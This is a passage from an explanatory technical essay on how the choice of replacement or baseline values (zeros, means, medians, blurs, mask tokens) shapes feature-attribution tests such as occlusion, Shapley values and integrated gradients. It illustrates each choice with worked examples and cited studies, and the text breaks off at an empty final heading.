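# Choosing Replacement Values for Counterfactual Tests of Neural Network Inputs

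## What replacing an input measures

A neural network is a mathematical function whose internal numbers come from fitting it to examples. It takes an input, such as a photograph, a patient's record or a paragraph of text, and returns an output, such as a label, a probability, a forecast or more text. People who build, buy or audit these systems often need to know which parts of the input an output depends on. For example, they may want to know whether a lending model uses the applicant's postcode, or whether an X-ray classifier responds to the lungs or to the hospital's marker in the corner of the film. A common way to find out is an input intervention, which means changing the part in question, holding the rest fixed, running the network again and measuring the change in output. The part being tested is called the feature, and it may be a patch of pixels, a word, a table column, a video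 frame, an instruction or a whole image.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies the reasoning behind replacing an input with the method of difference, described by the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. The method compares two cases that agree in every circumstance but one and attributes any difference in the result to that circumstance. It is easy to apply to software because, as *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) points out, anyone with access to a computer system can change its inputs and observe the outputs. The test supports causal claims only about the system's behavior. For example, it may establish that a credit model's score depends on income, but not that income makes people repay.

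### Why removal means substitution

Most networks cannot run with a feature removed and nothing put in its place. A network with ten inputs is a function of ten numbers, and its output is undefined when one is missing, just as x₁ × x₂ is undefined without a value for x₁. Several explanation methods are based on game theory, where a player can stay out of a coalition. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, a 2020 article in the journal Distill, contrasts this with machine learning, where most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing inputs. The experimenter therefore has to supply a replacement value, which the network processes like any other.

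The value that replaces an input is the substitute value, which much of the literature calls the baseline or the reference. No substitute is automatically neutral. The Distill article gives the example of a health model that has blood sugar as an input. If the model has correctly learned that low blood sugar is dangerous, it will treat a zero as an emergency, even if the zero was meant as "unknown".

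Some methods avoid substitution, but each has limitations. Covert and colleagues describe methods that train a separate model for every set of features, so that each model runs without the missing ones. The performance of a retrained model is evidence more about what the data contain than about what the original network does. Other developers train a network on inputs with gaps, marking each gap with a zero, until zero works as a signal for "missing". This helps only with networks trained that way. Language models accept text of varying length, so a tester can delete a word outright, but doing so also changes the sentence's grammar and meaning.

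### The effect of a replacement

Write x for the original input, f(x) for the output, S for the set of features under test and b for their substitute values. The effect of the intervention is

effect of S relative to b = f(x) − f(x with S set to b).

A positive effect means that the original values produce a higher output than the substitutes do. Because the formula includes b, it measures the effect of S only relative to b, not whether S matters in general.

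The measured effect of an input can depend heavily on the value that replaces it, even in a very small function. Let f = x₁ × x₂, and take the input (3, 2), where the output is 6. Replacing x₁ by 0 brings the output to 0, an effect of 6. Now suppose that x₁ takes the values 1, 3 and 5 equally often in the data. Replacing x₁ by its mean, 3, gives an effect of 0 because the mean happens to equal the original value. Drawing the replacement from {1, 3, 5} gives outputs of 2, 6 and 10, and so effects of 4, 0 and −4. The average of these effects is 0, and the average of their absolute values is 8/3, or about 2.67.

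The function was the same throughout, but the effect of x₁ here is 2 × (3 − b), so it can take any value, depending on b. The signed average shows whether the present value of x₁ raises the output above its usual level, while the absolute average shows how far the output tends to move when x₁ varies. Absolute changes cannot cancel, so random variation in the output inflates them. This is one reason to compare them with the changes from reference edits, which are edits that should not affect the output.

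If f always returns the same output for the same input, a single non-zero effect proves that f depends on the feature for at least some inputs. A zero effect doesn't prove that f ignores the feature, because the replacement may equal the original value or the other features may mask the dependence. For example, if f is the product x₁x₂ and x₂ is 0, replacing x₁ never changes the output.

Several papers argue on other grounds that an input's effect is relative to the baseline b. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) draws on research into how people explain things to each other, which holds that an explanation always answers a question of the form "Why P rather than Q?". *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022) makes the stronger claim that, for a regression model, which predicts a quantity, dividing a prediction among the inputs is an ill-defined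 task until someone fixes a baseline. The claim applies even to very simple models, so the need for b comes from the question, and making a model more transparent would not remove it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction into contributions, concludes that all of them rely on assumptions, which researchers should report along with the scores.

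### Three choices in every removal method

Choosing the replacement value is one of three decisions in such a test. Covert and colleagues showed that 26 explanation methods, many of which looked unrelated, all simulate the removal of features. The methods differ in how they remove features, which model output they measure and how they summarise the changes. These three choices can be combined freely, and by recombining them Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods. Some of the existing methods compare as follows.

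| Method | What replaces the feature | Output watched | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zero | One prediction | Effect of removing each feature alone |
| PredDiff | Values plausible given nearby features | One prediction | Effect of removing each feature alone |
| Permutation test | Values from the feature's overall distribution | Error over a whole dataset | Effect of removing each feature alone |
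| RISE | Zero | One prediction | Average output over random subsets that keep the feature |
| LIME, for images | A default chosen by the user, such as grey | One prediction | Coefficients of a simple additive model |
| KernelSHAP | Values from the overall distribution of the missing features | One prediction | Shapley value |

Occlusion and PredDiff differ only in the substitute, so if they give different results for an image, the substitute is the reason. Comparing occlusion with a permutation test is harder because they differ in two ways.

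The choice of output alone can determine the result. Fernández-Loría and colleagues distinguish a model's prediction from the decision a system makes based on it, and show that a feature with a large influence on the prediction may have none on the decision. In the product example, if a system acts whenever the output exceeds 1, replacing x₁ with 1 lowers the output from 6 to 2 but doesn't change the decision.

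Removing features one at a time gives a misleading summary when the features work together. In the product, setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output by 6, and so does setting x₂ to 0 or setting both to 0, so the separate effects add up to twice the output. When features duplicate each other, the separate effects add up to too little. If f returns the larger of two inputs and both are 1, setting either to 0 has no effect, but setting both to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The same problem occurs in images. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) covered parts of a photograph with grey squares and found that the resulting map of important regions centred on the main subject only when the squares were large.

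### Shapley values

One response to this difficulty is to remove a feature in every possible company and average the results. The formula comes from Lloyd Shapley's work of 1953 on cooperative games, where it divides a payoff fairly among players. Here the features are the players. Let N be the set of all n features, and let v(K) be the output when the features in K keep their original values and all others take their substitutes. The Shapley value of feature i is

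φᵢ = Σ [ |K|! (n − |K| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(K ∪ {i}) − v(K) ],

where the sum runs over every subset K that leaves out i, and |K| is the number of features in K. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i returns from its substitute to its original value. The first is a weight, equal to the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in K come before i. So the calculation amounts to starting from b, restoring the features one after another in every order, and averaging the change at the moment when i returns.

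In the product example with both substitutes at 0, restoring x₁ first leaves the output at 0, and restoring it second raises the output from 0 to 6. The average, 3, is the Shapley value of x₁, and by symmetry also that of x₂. With a single b for each feature, Shapley values always add up to f(x) − f(b), here 6, so they avoid the double counting. They still depend on b. With both substitutes at 1, the values are 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. With x₁'s substitute at its mean of 3 and x₂'s at 0, the values are 0 for x₁ and 6 for x₂.

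Advocates of Shapley values often appeal to a theorem that no other division satisfies a certain list of reasonable conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that the theorem starts from a given v, whereas in machine learning the analyst has to construct v by deciding how to represent an absent feature. Different constructions give very different scores, and analysts can cite the theorem in support of each. Sundararajan and Najmi propose Baseline Shapley, which fixes one substitute input, as in the calculation above. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common alternatives, which sample the missing values from their overall distribution, from a distribution conditioned on the features that remain, or according to a causal model of the data.

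*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A model scores applicants to a moving company on two yes-or-no features, being male and being a good lifter. It ignores lifting and gives every man a score of 1 and every woman 0. In the assumed population, 90 per cent of applicants are men. For a man who lifts well, KernelSHAP draws substitutes from that population, where the average score is already 0.9, so it assigns 0.10 to his sex. A method called IME draws "male" and "not male" with equal chance and assigns 0.50 to his sex. The original form of SHAP draws values that fit the features still present. Since every good lifter in this population is a man, it assigns 0.05 to sex and 0.05 to lifting. An auditor checking whether the model discriminates could thus get any of three different results, all from exact Shapley values. Both 0.10 and 0.50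 are correct, but they compare the man with different groups of applicants. The equal split is the most misleading for that auditor because it assigns credit to a feature the model does not use.

### Integrated gradients

The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so nobody can compute Shapley values exactly for an image. Gradients take much less computation. The gradient of a network at x is the rate at which the output changes for a tiny change in each input, and it requires no replacement value. But it describes the network only near x. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-input network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although replacing the input with 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

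Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the substitute input b to x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ] dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input to f moves from b to x. The integral is the average gradient along this path, and the factor in front is the distance that feature i moves. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the integral. The attributions should add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. If the two values don't match closely, the calculation needs more steps.

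For the product, integrated gradients give x₁ a score of (3 − b₁)(2 + b₂)/2. With both substitutes at 0, this is 3, the same as the Shapley value. The two methods can give different scores even when they use the same substitutes. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, evaluated at (1, 3) with substitutes of 0. Because x₁ is the smaller input all along the straight line between (0, 0) and (1, 3), integrated gradients give it the whole output of 1, while the Shapley values are one half each. They consider a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

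The substitute enters the formula twice, as the start of the path and in the factor xᵢ − bᵢ. A feature that equals its substitute therefore gets a score of exactly zero, however much the network depends on it. The same issue affects some formulas that don't show b. One popular shortcut multiplies each input by its gradient, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) explains that this approximates the difference from an all-zero input. The researchers compared such methods on a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that physicists use as a simple model of chaos. When the comparison kept the sign of each score, plain gradients were almost uncorrelated with the methods that have a hidden zero (between −0.08 and 0.02). The researchers could check both families of methods against the known equations, and concluded that they measure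 different things.

The usual tests for grading attribution methods also need a replacement value, because they delete the features that a method scores highest and measure how the output changes. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that the ranking of the methods is highly sensitive to the choice of replacement value.

### What the comparison is for

If every effect is relative, the purpose of the test has to determine the choice of b. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) draws this conclusion for features that depend on each other, where changing how substitutes are sampled changes the question. Three purposes are common, and they can require different substitutes for the same feature. Suppose the product models a shop's revenue, with x₁ the price and x₂ the number of items sold.

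Sometimes the aim is to find what the model would output without access to the price. The replacement should then contain no information about the actual price. Averaging the output over the prices 1, 3 and 5 gives 6, the same as the output at the actual price of 3, so knowing the price did not change the estimate. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer a single input that has no signal and a score near zero, such as a black image. A low score alone is not enough, because someone could make tiny changes to a picture of a microscope that drive its score for "elephant" to zero. The attributions would then reflect the altered picture as well as the input under study.

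A second aim is to compare the input with a specific alternative. If the shop had kept last year's price of 1, the output would have been 2, an effect of 4. For this aim, the replacement should carry specific information, so a blank would be a mistake. When a bank's system flags a card payment made abroad, Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest replacing the location with the cardholder's own country. For weather models, Higgs and colleagues mention the average for the day of the year, a reference forecast or another run from the same set of forecasts. Each of these is a reasonable choice of b, depending on the question.

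Predicting behaviour under a realistic change is harder. Suppose the shop is about to raise its price to 5. An input intervention holds sales at 2 and gives an output of 10. If customers respond by buying only 1 item, the model will receive (5, 1) and return 5. Holding the other inputs fixed makes the intervention a clean test of the function, but a poor forecast here. A better forecast would change the linked features together, which requires knowledge from outside the model about how they are linked. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions become causal only under assumptions about the process behind the data, which researchers rarely state and even more rarely satisfy.

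Whatever the aim, the replacement may produce an off-distribution input, one unlike those in the model's training data, even when each value is ordinary on its own. In the hiring example, no woman in the population is a good lifter, yet both KernelSHAP and IME run the model on a woman who is. In the Lorenz-63 system, zero is an ordinary value for some of the variables, but Higgs and colleagues note that the system never visits the state in which all three are zero. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, caution that a model may behave erratically on such inputs. The risk is greater for methods that run the network many times, since Shapley values depend on mixtures of x and b, and integrated gradients depend on points between them.

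The difference f(x) − f(x with S set to b) is still computed correctly when the altered input is off-distribution, but it becomes weaker evidence of how much S mattered. When a classifier's score falls after someone blacks out part of a photograph, the hidden part may have mattered, or the network may be responding to a kind of black square that was absent from its training data. The size of the fall does not distinguish the two. If the marks of removal push predictions systematically in one direction, the error is called missingness bias, and averaging over more photographs does not remove it.

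## Zeros, black pixels and mask tokens

The most common substitute value is zero, which means black in many image formats. *XAI-Units* (2025), a set of tests for explanation methods, uses zero by default because people usually consider it neutral. Using zero also takes little compute and gives the same result on every run. When Ancona and colleagues chose zero in 2017, the main alternative was to average the output over plausible contents for the hidden patch. That could take hours for a single image, and they thought it improved the results only marginally.

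### The argument for zero

Each unit in a typical network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed function g to the sum:

output of a unit = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + bias).

Setting x₁ to zero deletes the term w₁x₁, which looks very much like removing the feature. If every bias is also zero and g(0) = 0, as with ReLU, an all-zero input produces zeros in every layer and a score of zero for every class, so it favours none of them. Ancona and colleagues offer this as one possible justification for using zeros. They add that networks with biases often give scores near zero for this input too, and call the choice "reasonable, although arbitrary".

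Trained networks usually have biases, and a bias can make zero an extreme value. For example, a unit might output max(0, 36 − x), where x is a patient's temperature in degrees Celsius. A healthy patient at 37 degrees produces an output of 0. Setting x to zero removes the term that offsets the bias, so the unit outputs 36, which is more than any living patient could produce.

The argument also concerns an input of all zeros, whereas most tests replace only some features. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that black is an arbitrary choice when it covers only part of an image. For example, a unit without a bias that outputs max(0, x₂ − x₁) gives 0 for both (0, 0) and (3, 2), but changing only x₁ to zero in (3, 2) raises the output to 2.

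The third difficulty is that developers usually rescale the data before training. Standardisation subtracts a feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so zero then represents the mean. If patients' temperatures average 37 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5, a zero inserted after standardisation represents a patient at 37 degrees. A zero inserted before standardisation becomes −74, which is 74 standard deviations below the mean. Two testers who report "we replaced the temperature with zero" may therefore have run different experiments.

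| Input and scaling | What zero stands for |
|---|---|
| Photograph, brightness from 0 to 1 | Black |
| Handwritten digit, from −1 to 1 (stroke) | Mid-grey, halfway between background and stroke |
| Temperature in degrees Celsius | The freezing point of water |
| Lorenz-63 system, raw units | A point of unstable balance that the system never visits |
| Lorenz-63 system, standardised | The mean state |

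In their digit experiments, Ancona and colleagues scaled the images such that "removing" a background pixel meant painting it grey. For the Lorenz-63 system, Higgs and colleagues consider the standardised zero easier to interpret because the scores then explain departures from the average prediction. However, the system may not be able to reach the mean state. They also regard zero as a natural reference for images in which dark pixels are mostly uninformative background.

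Rescaling also weakens the argument from biases. If x = m + s·z, where m is the mean, s the standard deviation and z the standardised value, then w·x = w·s·z + w·m. The constant w·m acts as a bias, so the same function can have no biases in one set of units and several in another. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) added a constant image of a hand-drawn cat to every input to show how attributions can misrepresent a model when the implications of the reference point are unclear.

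### Features that already equal the constant

Integrated gradients multiply the average gradient by xᵢ − bᵢ, so a feature that equals its baseline value bᵢ scores zero. This applies to every black pixel when the baseline is black. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows this with Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. When the network recognises a killer whale, the map of important pixels leaves out the black parts of the animal. An interactive figure lets readers choose another colour as the baseline, and pixels of that colour then lose their importance. Similarly, with a baseline of zero, a blood sugar reading of zero would get no importance even though it would be fatal.

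Occlusion with black also can't show whether a black pixel matters, since painting it black leaves the image unchanged. Conversely, *GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2021) reports that constant baselines often overemphasise the areas that differ most from them. Sarpong and Commey explain that the score mixes a pixel's importance to the model with its distance from zero.

When the baseline is a black image, the method gives no credit to the black back of a whale, because those pixels match the baseline. In one sense this is what the method is meant to do, since the baseline represents absence and absent features should receive no credit. But few people who ask why a network recognised a whale have a comparison with a black image in mind.

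In medical data, a missing signal may be a sign of disease. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, discuss manometry, which records pressure along the gullet as a patient swallows. Low values can mean that the normal muscle contractions are absent. A zero baseline is close to those values, so the factor xᵢ − bᵢ is close to zero where the explanation should be strongest. A collapsed lung can cause a similar problem on a chest X-ray, where the sign may be a missing lung boundary. Geiger and colleagues also built artificial data in which they knew the healthy version of each input. As they moved the baseline from that version towards zeros, the attributions gradually became less accurate.

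The Distill article compares several ways to keep pixels from matching their replacement values. One is to give each pixel the value farthest from its own. This rules out a match, but the resulting image contains so much information about the original that it hardly represents missing input. A blurred copy of the image favours pixels that differ from their neighbours. Random noise can match a pixel by chance, but averaging over many noise images corrects this. The last option is to average over real training images.

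The researchers compared these baselines on 1,000 correctly classified images. They replaced the pixels ranked highest by each map with either a mean value or blurred pixels, and recorded how fast the score of the correct class fell. Baselines made of training images or uniform noise did better than most. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also used blurring. In a second test, which covered a box around the centre of each map, all the baselines performed alike and only slightly better than a random map. The researchers did not name a best baseline.

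The result for blurring suggests that a test can favour explanations that use the same replacement value as the test. *Back to the Baseline* proves this for zero in a linear model. When the test deletes features by setting them to zero, the best-scoring methods include occlusion, RISE, and integrated gradients. When the test uses uniform noise instead, the best methods are different. A good result for zero on a test that uses zeros is therefore only weak evidence that zero is a good replacement value.

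### Black patches as evidence

A black square adds a dark shape with four straight edges to a photograph, and the network may respond to that shape. Many classifiers return probabilities that add up to one, so a square that raises the probability of "crossword puzzle" must lower the combined probability of the other classes. The probability of "cat" can then fall even if the square covers nothing relevant to cats.

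Jain and colleagues, for example, blacked out patches of a flatworm photograph in three ways, covering the most prominent regions, the least prominent regions or random ones. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, misclassified the image every time, as a crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle or cliff dwelling. Black squares scattered over a pale picture look something like a crossword, so the network appears to have classified the mask rather than the flatworm.

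A substitute can also supply false evidence through its meaning, as a blood sugar of zero does in the health model.

### Missingness bias

In 2022, Jain and colleagues compared missingness bias in ResNet-50 and ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and needs a value at every pixel. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, labels each with its position and processes them as a set. The researchers could therefore delete patches from the input to ViT-S, but they had to black them out for ResNet-50.

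ResNet-50 and ViT-S had both been trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The test used 10,000 of these images and removed patches of 16 × 16 pixels step by step. With half of each image blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while ViT-S's remained spread almost evenly over the classes. ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly when the least prominent patches were removed first, which suggests that the mask caused the changes, not the lost content. Once a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones. ViT-S usually kept its prediction or moved to a related class.

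This comparison changes both the network and the method of removal. To separate their effects, the researchers also painted patches black for ViT-S. The transformer still showed much less bias than ResNet-50, but more than when they deleted its patches, so both the network and the method of removal affected the bias.

Jain and colleagues found similar bias when they instead filled the patches with the average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel. Blurring reduced the bias, but the blurred patches still revealed some of what they were meant to hide. Very large patches also caused less bias than small ones.

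The bias also affected explanations. LIME hides random combinations of regions and fits a simple model to the results, giving each region a score. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight mask colours and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed hardly more than random rankings would. When the researchers blacked out the top-ranked regions, the network changed its answers at about the same rate whether the ranking came from its own explanation, another network's explanation or chance. For ViT-S with deleted patches, removing the regions ranked highest by its own explanation changed its answers most often.

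Replacing patches with black can also distort a transformer's predictions. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labels "tumor". The transformer gives the same label when it sees only part of the relevant area, but masking irrelevant regions while leaving the tumour visible changes the label to "healthy". Across the dataset, masking pushed predictions towards "healthy" even when it spared the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be. A tester who saw only the changed label might conclude that the masked regions contained the evidence for the tumour. Some of these scans already have black areas, so the transformer had probably seen black patches before, but not in these places or numbers.

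### Two scientific cases

Particle physicists use networks to pick out rare collisions that may reveal new particles. In *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) trained a network on simulated collisions to separate a hypothetical pair of heavy quarks from ten kinds of ordinary background event. They then asked which measurements made the signal stand out. They objected to a baseline of zeros because some measurements cannot be zero, an angle of zero is a specific direction, and an all-zero event generally corresponds to no physical object. Instead, they used about 200 background events as baselines and averaged the resulting attributions.

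The total momentum at right angles to the beam ranked first with every baseline, but the rankings differed below that. The physicists expected the momentum of one detected particle, a lepton, and the energy missing from the event to be important, because both should be high in signal events, but neither was among the top measurements with the zero baseline. To check the rankings, Bardhan and colleagues retrained the network on only the highest-ranked measurements. The rankings from background events gave better accuracy until the list reached about 15 measurements, and accuracy levelled off at around 12 measurements.

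This is good evidence that averaging over background events found more useful measurements, but weaker evidence about what the original network relied on, because a retrained network can use the data differently. When the researchers weighted all the background processes equally, averaging still ranked the masses of certain particle jets among the top five, as the zero baseline did, although these masses hardly separate signal from background. These masses ranked lower when the researchers weighted each process by how often it occurs.

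The climate example in *Carefully choose the baseline* uses a network that takes a map of one year's temperatures at 10,512 points in a single simulated climate. It estimates the global temperature averaged over 80 simulations, so it has to ignore natural fluctuations such as El Niño. For the 2022 map, the network returned 15.4°C, which the paper explains relative to four baselines.

| Baseline map | Network's output | Difference to explain | Where the main contributions lie |
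|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | About 0°C | +15.4°C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average for 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| Simulated year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average for 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

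Relative to zero, the planet is above freezing because the tropics and subtropics are hot. A researcher studying global warming would want the second comparison, in which the Himalayas are prominent and much of the deep tropics is not. For each baseline, integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, gave almost identical maps, so the differences came from the baselines. Some methods, such as multiplying the input by the gradient, implicitly use a zero baseline. A researcher who applied one of them to this network's raw temperatures would get the first explanation, even if they wanted the second.

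No map in the training or test data had 0°C everywhere, yet the network gave a sensible output of about 0°C for such a map. The researchers describe the task as close to linear, which probably explains why the network extrapolated so well. Using the zero baseline changed the question being tested but didn't make the network malfunction. For ResNet-50, however, the black patches disrupted the predictions.

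### Constants that the model has learned

There is a good theoretical case that a constant is a sound substitute if the model learned during training that it means "missing". Suppose that training replaces randomly chosen features with a marker and minimizes the squared error of the model's predictions of a quantity y. For an input with some features hidden, the best possible output is the average of y among all cases that share the visible values. The difference between the outputs with and without the marker then measures how much the hidden features changed the estimate, which is what many testers want to know.

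The argument requires the gaps to be random. If doctors order a blood test only for patients who look ill, a missing result is evidence of health, and a model trained on those records will use it as such. The marker must also differ from every real value. Ancona and colleagues note that a baseline chosen from the ordinary range of inputs is ambiguous, because a real feature may have that value. A mask token, a symbol reserved for hidden words or image patches, avoids this ambiguity because no real word or patch can equal it. But the token has no learned meaning for a model if it was absent from the training data. Sridhar and colleagues replaced words in medical exam questions with an invented placeholder and also found missingness bias in a language model.

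Experiments support the reply when training included the marker. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out at random. The new network changed its answers much less often under masking, and its own LIME explanations now did better than those from other networks and random ones. ViT-S hardly changed after similar training with deleted patches, because deletion already worked well for it. Sridhar and colleagues also found that training on masked inputs reduced the bias.

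A model's built-in handling of missing values can make the bias worse than filling the gaps with means. Sridhar and colleagues found this with XGBoost, a program that builds decision trees, on two medical datasets, one on breast cancer and one on fetal heart monitoring. A possible reason is that a model trained on complete records has had no examples of gaps to learn from.

A bank also can't audit the credit model it already uses by testing a copy retrained with masks. Jain and colleagues warn that the findings may not hold for the original. Even if the model in use was trained with the marker, the test should hide about as much of the input as training did, because Sridhar and colleagues found that the severity of the bias depends strongly on the fraction hidden.

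## Means, medians and blurred inputs

Many testers replace a feature with its mean because the mean comes from the data and so seems less arbitrary than zero. Unlike zero, the mean represents the same quantity in any units. For example, a mean of 37°C is the same temperature as 98.6°F. Sarpong and Commey list the population mean and a blurred image among the common reference points.

### Averages that describe nothing real

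The mean of many inputs may not resemble any of them. Thousands of unrelated photographs average to a nearly uniform greyish-brown image. A patch of that colour in the middle of a photograph is still a flat shape with sharp edges. This may be why Jain and colleagues found about as much missingness bias with the average colour as with black.

Means and medians cause worse problems for categories. A model usually receives a category in one-hot encoding, as several columns with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. Suppose 40 per cent of a shop's customers pay by card, 35 per cent in cash and 25 per cent by transfer. A card payment is then (1, 0, 0), and the mean is (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), a payment made partly in all three ways. Taking the median of each column gives (0, 0, 0), which represents no payment method. The most common category is at least a possible value, but inserting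 it changes nothing for the 40 per cent who already pay by card. Angles cause a similar problem. Winds from 350° and 10° both blow from nearly due north, but the mean of the two angles is 180°, which is due south.

For an ordinary numerical feature, the median is often safer than the mean. With an odd number of records it is always a value from the data, and a few extreme records hardly change it. It also corresponds to the same value after some transformations that change the mean, such as taking logarithms. For incomes of 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000, the median is 100,000 with or without logarithms. The mean is 370,000, but the mean of the logarithms corresponds to an income of 100,000, so two testers who both used the mean could insert very different incomes.

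### The output at the mean and the mean output

Even when the mean is a perfectly ordinary value, the model's output at the mean can differ from its average output. Let X be a feature value drawn at random from the data, with mean μ and variance σ². If f is linear, f(μ) equals the mean of f(X). If f is curved,

mean of f(X) ≈ f(μ) + ½ f″(μ) σ²,

where f″ measures the curvature. For f(x) = x² and the values 1, 3 and 5, the output at the mean is 9, but the mean output is 35/3, or about 11.67. The gap of 8/3 is the variance.

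Linked features also produce a gap. Suppose the shop sells 3, 2 and 1 items at prices of 1, 3 and 5. Its revenues are 3, 6 and 5, which average about 4.67. The mean price times the mean number of items sold is 6, which overstates the average because the shop sells fewer items at higher prices.

The discrepancy is largest when the data have two peaks with nothing between them. For example, a feature might always be +2 or −2, equally often, and a model might output 1 when the feature's absolute value exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise. The model then outputs 1 on all real data. The feature's mean is 0, where the model outputs 0, so substituting the mean gives an effect of 1 for every record. This is the largest effect the model can produce, even though the feature's real variation never changes the output.

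The effect of 1 shows that the function depends on the feature, but it is a poor estimate of how much the feature matters on the data the model receives. Averaging the output over sampled real values would give an effect of 0.

The result also depends on the proportions in the sample. If a share p of the records has the value +2, the mean is 4p − 2. At 70 per cent the mean is 0.8 and the measured effect is 1, while at 80 per cent the mean is 1.2 and the effect is 0. Two testers with different samples could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The median is +2 in both samples and gives an effect of 0. With an even split, however, most software returns the midpoint, 0, as the median, and the problem recurs.

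Some analysts use several means instead of one. Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, mentions cluster centres, which summarise groups of similar records, as a common choice of background data. Two clusters would recover −2 and +2 here. This works only if the clusters separate the peaks that affect the model's output, which is hard to check with hundreds of features.

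### What a mean leaves in place

Replacing a feature with its mean removes only its difference from that mean. In a linear model with weight w, the effect is w(x − μ), so the effect of temperature is zero for a patient whose temperature is average, however large w is. This is useful for finding what makes one patient unusual, but it can't measure how much the model relies on patients having a temperature near 37 degrees.

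Replacing part of an input with the mean can't show whether a model relies on a feature that never varies. If every X-ray from a hospital has the same marker in the same corner, the mean image has it too. Replacing that corner with the matching corner of the mean image leaves the marker in place, so the output doesn't change, even if the classifier would fail without the marker.

In time series, the effect of replacing a value with a mean depends on which mean the tester uses. *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik, 2020) tested explanations of forecasts made from 30-day windows of drugstore sales and 168-hour windows of household electricity use. The researchers replaced values with either the local mean, which averages the feature over the current window, or the global mean, which averages it over the whole dataset. They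 decided against random noise because it can add peaks and slopes, which are usually important for a forecast.

Suppose one shop averages 1,000 customers a day over the 30-day window, shops across the chain average 600, and the shop had 1,300 customers yesterday. Replacing yesterday's count with the local mean tests the effect of 300 extra customers. Replacing it with the global mean tests the effect of 700, which combines the effect of a busy day with that of a large shop. The local mean also includes the value it replaces, since yesterday is one of the 30 days averaged.

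The shop data include the store's number, which is constant within a window. Its local mean is the same number, so this substitute cannot show whether a forecast depends on the store. The global mean of the store numbers changes the input, but the new number identifies either no store or an arbitrary one.

### What a blur leaves in place

A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, which removes fine detail but keeps coarse shapes and colours. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* traces the use of blurring as a form of deletion to Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi, and describes it as close to people's intuition of missing information in an image.

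For example, if six pixels in a row have brightness 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9, and each takes the average of itself and its immediate neighbours, the row becomes 0, 0, 3, 6, 9, 9. Only the two pixels where dark meets bright change. With this blurred row as the baseline, integrated gradients would give the other four pixels a score of zero, because they equal their replacements. A classifier that recognises an orange by its colour might therefore keep its answer when the fruit is blurred, and the tester could wrongly conclude that the fruit was irrelevant. Blurring is a better test of whether the classifier needs the texture of the peel.

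The width of the blur determines how much information survives. A width of zero leaves the image unchanged, and a very wide blur turns it into a single colour close to the image's average. The Distill researchers set the width parameter to 20 for both their blurred baseline and the test that deleted pixels by blurring, and described their settings as somewhat arbitrary. Readers who are told only that a region was blurred can't tell how much information the test removed.

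Blurring may have reduced missingness bias in Jain and colleagues' tests because a blurred patch has softer edges and looks more like an ordinary out-of-focus photograph. But blurring also changes the input less than blacking it out, which would reduce the bias even if the network handled blur no better than black. A fair comparison would need substitutes that remove the same amount of information.

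Neighbouring pixels limit both methods because, as the Distill article points out, they reveal a great deal about a pixel's original value, whatever replaces it. Replacing scattered pixels with their means may therefore leave most of the picture recognisable, so a small effect doesn't show that the network ignored those pixels.

### Substitutes with a neutral output

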